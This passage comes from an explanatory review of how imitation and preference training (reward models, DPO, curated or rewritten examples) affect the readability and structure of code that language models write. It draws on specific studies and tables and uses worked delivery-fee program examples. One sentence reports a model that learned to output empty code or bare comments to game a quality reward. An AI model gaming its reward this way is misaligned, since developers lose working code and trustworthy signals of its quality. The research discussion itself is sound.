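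The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. Language models imitating human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on votes. These simulated judges may have shared people's preference for long answers. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that a rise in approval proves a model has learned what makes a technical answer good.

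Singhal and colleagues got a more encouraging result by removing pairs from the training data until longer answers no longer had an advantage. The new reward model's scores barely correlated with length (−0.09, down from 0.55), but its accuracy at predicting votes fell from 70% to 61.9%. The model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. The simulated judges still preferred them to the answers from ordinary training 57% of the time.

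The votes therefore contained useful information that the reward model didn't use because it relied on length instead. That information could have included a preference for readable code. However, Kadam notes that researchers haven't directly studied how this length effect changes code quality.

### Training on pairs chosen for structure

When every preference pair favours simpler code, preference training can make a model's code simpler. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, using solutions to APPS problems. They collected 120,833 programs, written by people and language models, that passed every available test. For each problem, they paired the solutions with the lowest and highest cyclomatic complexity and treated the simpler one as preferred, which gave 3,392 pairs.

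Despite the paper's title, a tool called Radon, not people, determined the winners by measuring complexity. The experiment therefore tests what training does with a perfectly consistent signal, not whether human raters provide one.

Yin and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the change in the model's own probabilities as the reward:

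r(answer) = β ln(new probability / starting probability)

DPO then adjusts the model so that the gap between the two rewards predicts the recorded choices, using the same formula as an ordinary reward model. The researchers compared DPO, imitation training on only the winning programs, and imitation training followed by DPO. For the three largest of their six models, the table shows the percentage of correct programs that were less complex than the solution supplied with APPS.

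| Model | Before | DPO | Imitation | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.0 | 63.2 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 33.8 | 59.9 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 45.7 | 68.9 | 96.9 | 97.5 |

DPO raised the share of simpler programs by 23 to 33 percentage points, a large change for a few thousand pairs. Training the models to imitate the winning programs raised it much more. DPO had much less effect on code smells, which are signs of poor design or style that a tool can detect. Across the six models, DPO changed the share of correct programs without smells by between −5.0 and +2.8 points, while imitation raised it by 6.7 to 15.5 points.

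DPO can fall short because it only has to make the losing program unlikely compared with the winner. It doesn't have to make the winner more likely. Consider a third delivery-fee program, C:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    return 5 * (not member and total < 50) + 10 * express
```

Python treats True as 1 and False as 0, so C returns the right fee for every order. Some programmers would admire it, and others would have to stop and work it out. Suppose a model writes A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, and trains on a single pair in which A beats B. Yin and colleagues use these probabilities to show that DPO can fully satisfy the preference by ending with A at 20%, B at 0% and C at 80%. A became rarer even though it won the comparison, and most of the model's output is now C, which nobody judged. In their experiments, DPO lowered the probability of both winning and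 losing answers.

Program C also shows the limits of complexity as a label. It scores 2, lower than the total for either A or B, although few people would call it the clearest of the three. Stronger training on such scores can produce useless code. Kadam cites a model that learned to write empty code or bare comments when its reward measured only quality. In another study, practically empty output got a perfect maintainability score. Yin and colleagues avoided this by counting only programs that passed their tests, but they measured success with the same kind of score that had chosen the training pairs. In Kadam's own experiments, the baseline was to have a tool pick the best of several attempts. Fine-tuned models clearly beat it only on the issue counts of the tools that had guided their training.

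*Mellum* (2025) describes a more practical use of preference training, on a model that completes code inside an editor. After imitation training, the model still tended to write verbose, hard-to-read code and sometimes empty placeholders. Its developers generated several completions for the same spot in a file, had a language model score them as good or bad, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. They report that the code became more compact and readable.

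Here too, the preferences came from a machine. How closely a language model's ratings match a programmer's seems to depend on the setup. Kadam cites a study in which a language model's readability scores for Python had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02). In Kadam's own evaluation, however, one AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with those of three software engineers.

No study in this group trained a model on programmers' choices between working programs and then measured how its code was organised. Kadam's review, which covers work up to October 2026, lists reward models for code quality among the areas with little research. Researchers could make a first attempt with NVIDIA's published code ratings by training one model on the ratings and another on tests, then having programmers compare only the programs that pass every test.

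## Did imitation training favour maintainable code?

Imitation training favoured maintainable code only when the example answers were maintainable. Yin and colleagues' models learned to write simpler programs because a tool had picked the simplest solutions for them to imitate.

What a model learned therefore depends on how its developers chose its examples. In the published accounts, they mostly used automated tests, code checkers and other language models. Human raters had some influence, usually indirect.

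### One task, two styles

Suppose an example answer to a prompt x consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ. Imitation training reduces this loss:

−ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In imitation training, the loss summed over an example's tokens equals −ln of the probability that the model writes the whole example, so the model is trained to reproduce a misleading comment in the same way as a clear function name.

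Programs A and C both answer the delivery-fee request correctly. Program A first defines named constants, starting with "STANDARD_FEE = 5", and gives each pricing rule its own function. Program C starts with "def" and does the whole calculation in one expression.

Suppose that 30 of 100 example answers to requests like this follow A's style and 70 follow C's. If the model chooses A's style with probability q, the average loss from that choice is

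−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

If 30% of the training examples are written like A, the imitation loss is lowest when the model writes like A 30% of the time. In preference training, if raters consistently favoured A by 60:40, the odds of A would rise whatever the original mixture was.

In use, a model can produce the more common style almost every time. Developers often run coding models at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. Programs A and C differ in their first token, so that token determines the style. At a temperature of 0.2, which Kadam used for single answers from open models, odds of 7 to 3 in favour of C become about 69 to 1. Users would see C almost 99% of the time, even though nearly a third of the examples looked like A.

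### Where the examples came from

Public repositories supplied far more programs to imitate than the contractors who wrote answers for InstructGPT, since code was a tiny part of that dataset. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, examined CodeSearchNet-Python, a widely used collection of 450,000 GitHub functions with descriptions. The automatic checker SonarQube found more than 200,000 code smells in it. About two-thirds were names that broke the usual conventions. Nearly 34,000 were functions whose logic was hard to follow, for example because of deep nesting, which is also the main fault of program B.

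Models do seem to pick up such habits. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports that smells in models' code correlate highly with those in human-written code, and suggests that the training data caused them. The correlation is weak evidence for this, though, because some tasks lead both people and models to write long or complicated functions. *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) found that two open models, CodeLlama 7B and Mistral 7B, scored above its threshold of 0.5 for 10 of 13 kinds of smell. It calculated these scores on code that already contained the smell, so they measure how well the models predict such code, not how often they would write it.

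Programming contests are another common source of training code. Contestants write for an automated grader and rarely need to change the program afterwards. *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes one solution that names a graph "d". Some contest code does have structure, however. Wen and colleagues trained a model to imitate contest code, and it used more helper functions before reinforcement learning than after.

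More recently, developers have had language models write the examples and kept the answers that pass tests. This filter doesn't separate A from C, because both pass. The remaining examples have the style of the model that wrote them, along with anything the developer asked for in the prompt.

### Llama 3's code examples

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail how Meta built its collection of fine-tuning examples. Code made up 14.9% of the examples in the main fine-tuning mix. Meta's models generated more than 2.7 million coding examples, and people curated only small amounts of the fine-tuning data by hand.

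About a million of the synthetic examples were dialogues that Meta checked by running the code. A model invented a programming problem from a random piece of code and then wrote a solution. Meta found that solutions improved when the prompt included general rules of good programming. It checked each solution with a linter, which reports style faults as well as errors, and with tests that the model had written. If a solution failed, the model revised it, and Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check. The prompt and the linter therefore favoured good style to some extent.

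Another 1.2 million examples covered explanation, documentation and debugging, where running the code is a weaker test of quality. For example, a model would add documentation to existing code, then try to rebuild the code from the documentation alone. Llama 3 compared the result with the original, and Meta kept the examples with the best scores. This comes close to testing whether a reader could learn what the code does from its documentation, but it rewards good documentation regardless of how the program is organised.

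For each prompt collected from human raters, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model picked the best. In later rounds, Meta used system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to request readable, well-documented code. The paper shows two versions of a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase. The version written under such a prompt has comments and more informative variable names, and it uses less memory. Each version is a single function, so the example shows better surface readability but no change in modularity.

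Earlier versions of Llama 3 then judged the chosen answers, giving one point for correctness and one for style. Meta kept only answers with both points. At first this lowered the model's benchmark scores, mainly because the filter removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they earned both points.

The explicit requests for readability therefore came from prompts and a model judge, not from raters' votes. Raters still influenced the results indirectly, because the reward model that picked the best answer was trained on their choices. About 6.9% of their comparisons involved code. They rated each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", and Meta trained the reward model only on the first two, so a "slightly better" rating had no effect on it.

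Raters could also edit the answer they preferred, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. Editing gave raters a more direct way to improve a program's structure, if they made the effort. But the reward model could only select from the answers it received. If the system prompt had already made all of them more readable, the reward model would have selected readable examples even if it gave no weight to readability.

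### Rewriting public code

A year later, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) went further in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* and had a language model rewrite the examples. Their dataset, SwallowCode, contains about 16 billion tokens of Python. They used it to continue a model's pretraining, which has the same objective as imitation training.

"Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code" describes a training dataset built from about 41 million pieces of public code. Filtering removed code with invalid syntax, then code that scored below 7 out of 10 on the linter Pylint, with an extra penalty for overly verbose comments. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the remaining 24.1 million pieces to follow Google's Python style guide, with descriptive names, modular functions and readable formatting. In a second pass, it made each piece self-contained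 and more efficient.

To decide whether to keep each step, Fujii and colleagues trained a model with and without it and compared test scores, mainly on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The style rewrite raised scores by 7 to 9 points, and the second pass added 5 to 6. They also had Llama score the code on ten criteria, including readability and modularity, and removed anything below 6. This raised scores by less than a point over the linter, so they left it out.

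Readable style stayed in SwallowCode because it helped models pass tests. Tests also played a part in Llama 3, where Meta changed how it applied its style filter because benchmark scores fell. Both developers wanted cleaner examples, but test results influenced which kinds of cleaning they kept.

Human ratings may also have influenced SwallowCode indirectly. The model that rewrote its code is a later member of the Llama 3 family, and raters' choices helped select Llama 3's training examples. If those choices affected the family's coding style, some of that style would have passed into SwallowCode and then into any model trained on it. Fujii and colleagues' experiments don't separate this influence from that of the style guide.

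Model judges are still used. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) describes training tasks in which a model fills in a missing function. Gemini 3 Flash screens each task by scoring a trial answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, executability, use of other software, readability and completeness, and then gives an overall score. These scores apply to the trial answer, not to the original function.

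### Copying winners or comparing pairs

Yin and colleagues compared imitation training with preference training on code smells, conciseness and complexity. They set aside 500 APPS problems for testing. For each of the other 4,500, they added ten solutions from each of three larger models to the human-written ones.

The preferences for these qualities also came from software. For smells, Pylint identified faulty solutions, and for each kind of fault the researchers paired a faulty solution with a randomly chosen winner that didn't have that fault, giving 9,077 pairs. For conciseness, they paired the solution with the most tokens with the one with the fewest, which was the winner, giving 3,349 pairs. As with complexity, they trained models either to imitate the winners or with direct preference optimization (DPO) on the pairs.

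The table shows results for the three largest models, as percentages of the programs that passed all tests. "Shorter" means shorter than the solution supplied with APPS.

| Model | No smells: before | DPO | Imitation | Shorter: before | DPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.1 | 84.9 | 94.8 | 43.3 | 49.7 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 83.8 | 83.6 | 91.2 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 91.5 |
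| Magicoder 6.7B | 85.7 | 80.7 | 92.4 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 93.4 |

Imitation shortened programs as reliably as it removed code smells, while DPO had little effect on length or made programs longer. The gap between the two methods looks smaller when measured by the share of problems for which at least one of five answers was both correct and free of smells. For Qwen, that share rose from 18.0% to 23.6% with imitation and to 23.0% with DPO. For the other two models, DPO lowered it slightly.

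Adding DPO after imitation produced the highest share of short programs in all six models tested, but it lowered the share of programs without code smells in five of them. Yin and colleagues expected such a difference. They argue that imitation is enough when a tool can confirm that an example is as good as possible, as with a program that has no detectable smells. The shortest known program might not be the shortest possible, so DPO still has room to improve on imitation.

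The conciseness results show that imitation training closely reproduces whatever the selection rule favoured. Yin and colleagues assume that people prefer concise code because it is easier to read. Yet users of Copilot Arena leaned towards longer suggestions. A rule that favours the fewest tokens would also choose program C over program A, so a model trained on its choices would learn to write code like program C.

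### Do cleaner examples produce cleaner code?

Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo clean up contest solutions in steps. The model gave variables descriptive names, then split each program into smaller functions, and the researchers checked every new version against the tests. The process succeeded for 94% of the 98,582 programs in one collection, typically adding three functions to each. Most of the changes the researchers inspected made sense, though some helper functions had poor names or just contained the old tangled code.

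Jain and colleagues then trained CodeLlama 7B on the original or the cleaned solutions. On introductory APPS problems, the model's first answer was correct 18.7% of the time after training on the originals, 19.2% with new names only and 22.7% with new names and functions. This gave developers who cared only about passing tests a reason to clean their examples. The paper includes one well-organised program that the trained model wrote, with separate functions for removing white rows and white columns from a grid, but Jain and colleagues measured only the correctness of the output, not its readability.

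Xue and colleagues did measure the output. They built a tool that uses a language model to remove code smells, applied it to CodeSearchNet-Python, and trained three models on the original functions and, separately, on the cleaned ones. Each model then wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions it hadn't trained on. The table shows how many smells SonarQube found, in total and excluding those about naming.

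| Model | All smells: before | Original data | Cleaned data | Without naming: before | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 | 36 | 75 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 | 32 | 43 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 11 |

This is the most direct evidence that cleaner examples lead to cleaner code. With only the examples changed, training on the cleaned data led to 61% to 83% fewer code smells than training on the original data. Most of the reduction came from better naming, but the other smells fell too.

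The evidence on structure is weaker. Functions with hard-to-follow logic fell from 35 to 11 in the first model, but only from 5 to 4 and from 10 to 6 in the others. SonarQube both identified the smells to remove and measured the result, and it may have overcounted the structural fixes. It counted 93% of the hard-to-follow functions in the training data as fixed, but two of the researchers checked a sample of 31 and agreed about only 61%. In 50 projects with working tests, 8.7% of the cleaned code no longer behaved as before.

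Even the models trained on the original functions produced only 15 to 17 smells per 100 functions, compared with about 45 per 100 in the dataset. This may be because the models wrote shorter or simpler functions than people did. Sampling can also suppress uncommon habits, as in the temperature example, so a fault found in a minority of training examples may rarely appear in the output.

Xue and colleagues also asked ten experienced developers what they would do with model-written snippets. The developers accepted 83.3% of the snippets without code smells as they were, and marked 76.7% of those with smells for refactoring, or restructuring. However, they had just read a description and an example of each smell, which is more help than most raters got. The result suggests that programmers will act on such faults once someone has described them.

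Clean examples seem to improve correctness too, at least in older models. In a separate test, Xue and colleagues had the Qwen model fill in missing lines of code. It got 81.6% right before training, 78.7% after training on the original data and 88.3% after training on the cleaned data.

Kadam found no such consistent benefit with two Gemma 4 models that were trained to imitate solutions that passed tests and triggered no warnings from code checkers. Kadam compared them with the untuned models, allowing each four attempts per problem. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the larger model fell from 94.0% to 87.4% and the smaller one rose from 86.4% to 88.7%. On contests held after the models' training data ended, neither model's correctness changed clearly.

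The same set of training examples can even look good on one measure and bad on another. Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, trained four small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on differently prepared examples. The table gives the models' average results on APPS, and higher is better in every column.

| Training examples | Problems solved (%) | Smell score (0–10) | Maintainability Index (0–100) |
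|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 8.80 | 5.43 | 58.44 |
| The 20% with the most consistent style | 9.45 | 5.44 | 63.30 |
| Solutions without errors or severe warnings | 9.70 | 5.66 | 61.11 |
| Solutions reformatted by tools | 10.00 | 5.66 | 58.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions, if they passed the tests | 14.15 | 5.83 | 55.05 |

Examples that a stronger model wrote and tests approved gave the best results for correctness and smells but the worst Maintainability Index. One might conclude that selecting examples by tests makes code harder to maintain. The formula for the index gives a reason for doubt:

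index = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171

Here L is the number of lines, G is cyclomatic complexity, and V is Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators and names. Results below zero count as zero. Halving the number of lines adds 6.6 points, while removing a branch adds only 0.13. Longer programs could therefore explain the entire fall of 3.4 points in the last row, since code about 40% longer would lose that much through L alone.

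Program A has 11 lines and program C has 2, which puts C about 16 points ahead on line count alone. If a developer replaced every C in a training set with an A, the index would show a loss of maintainability.
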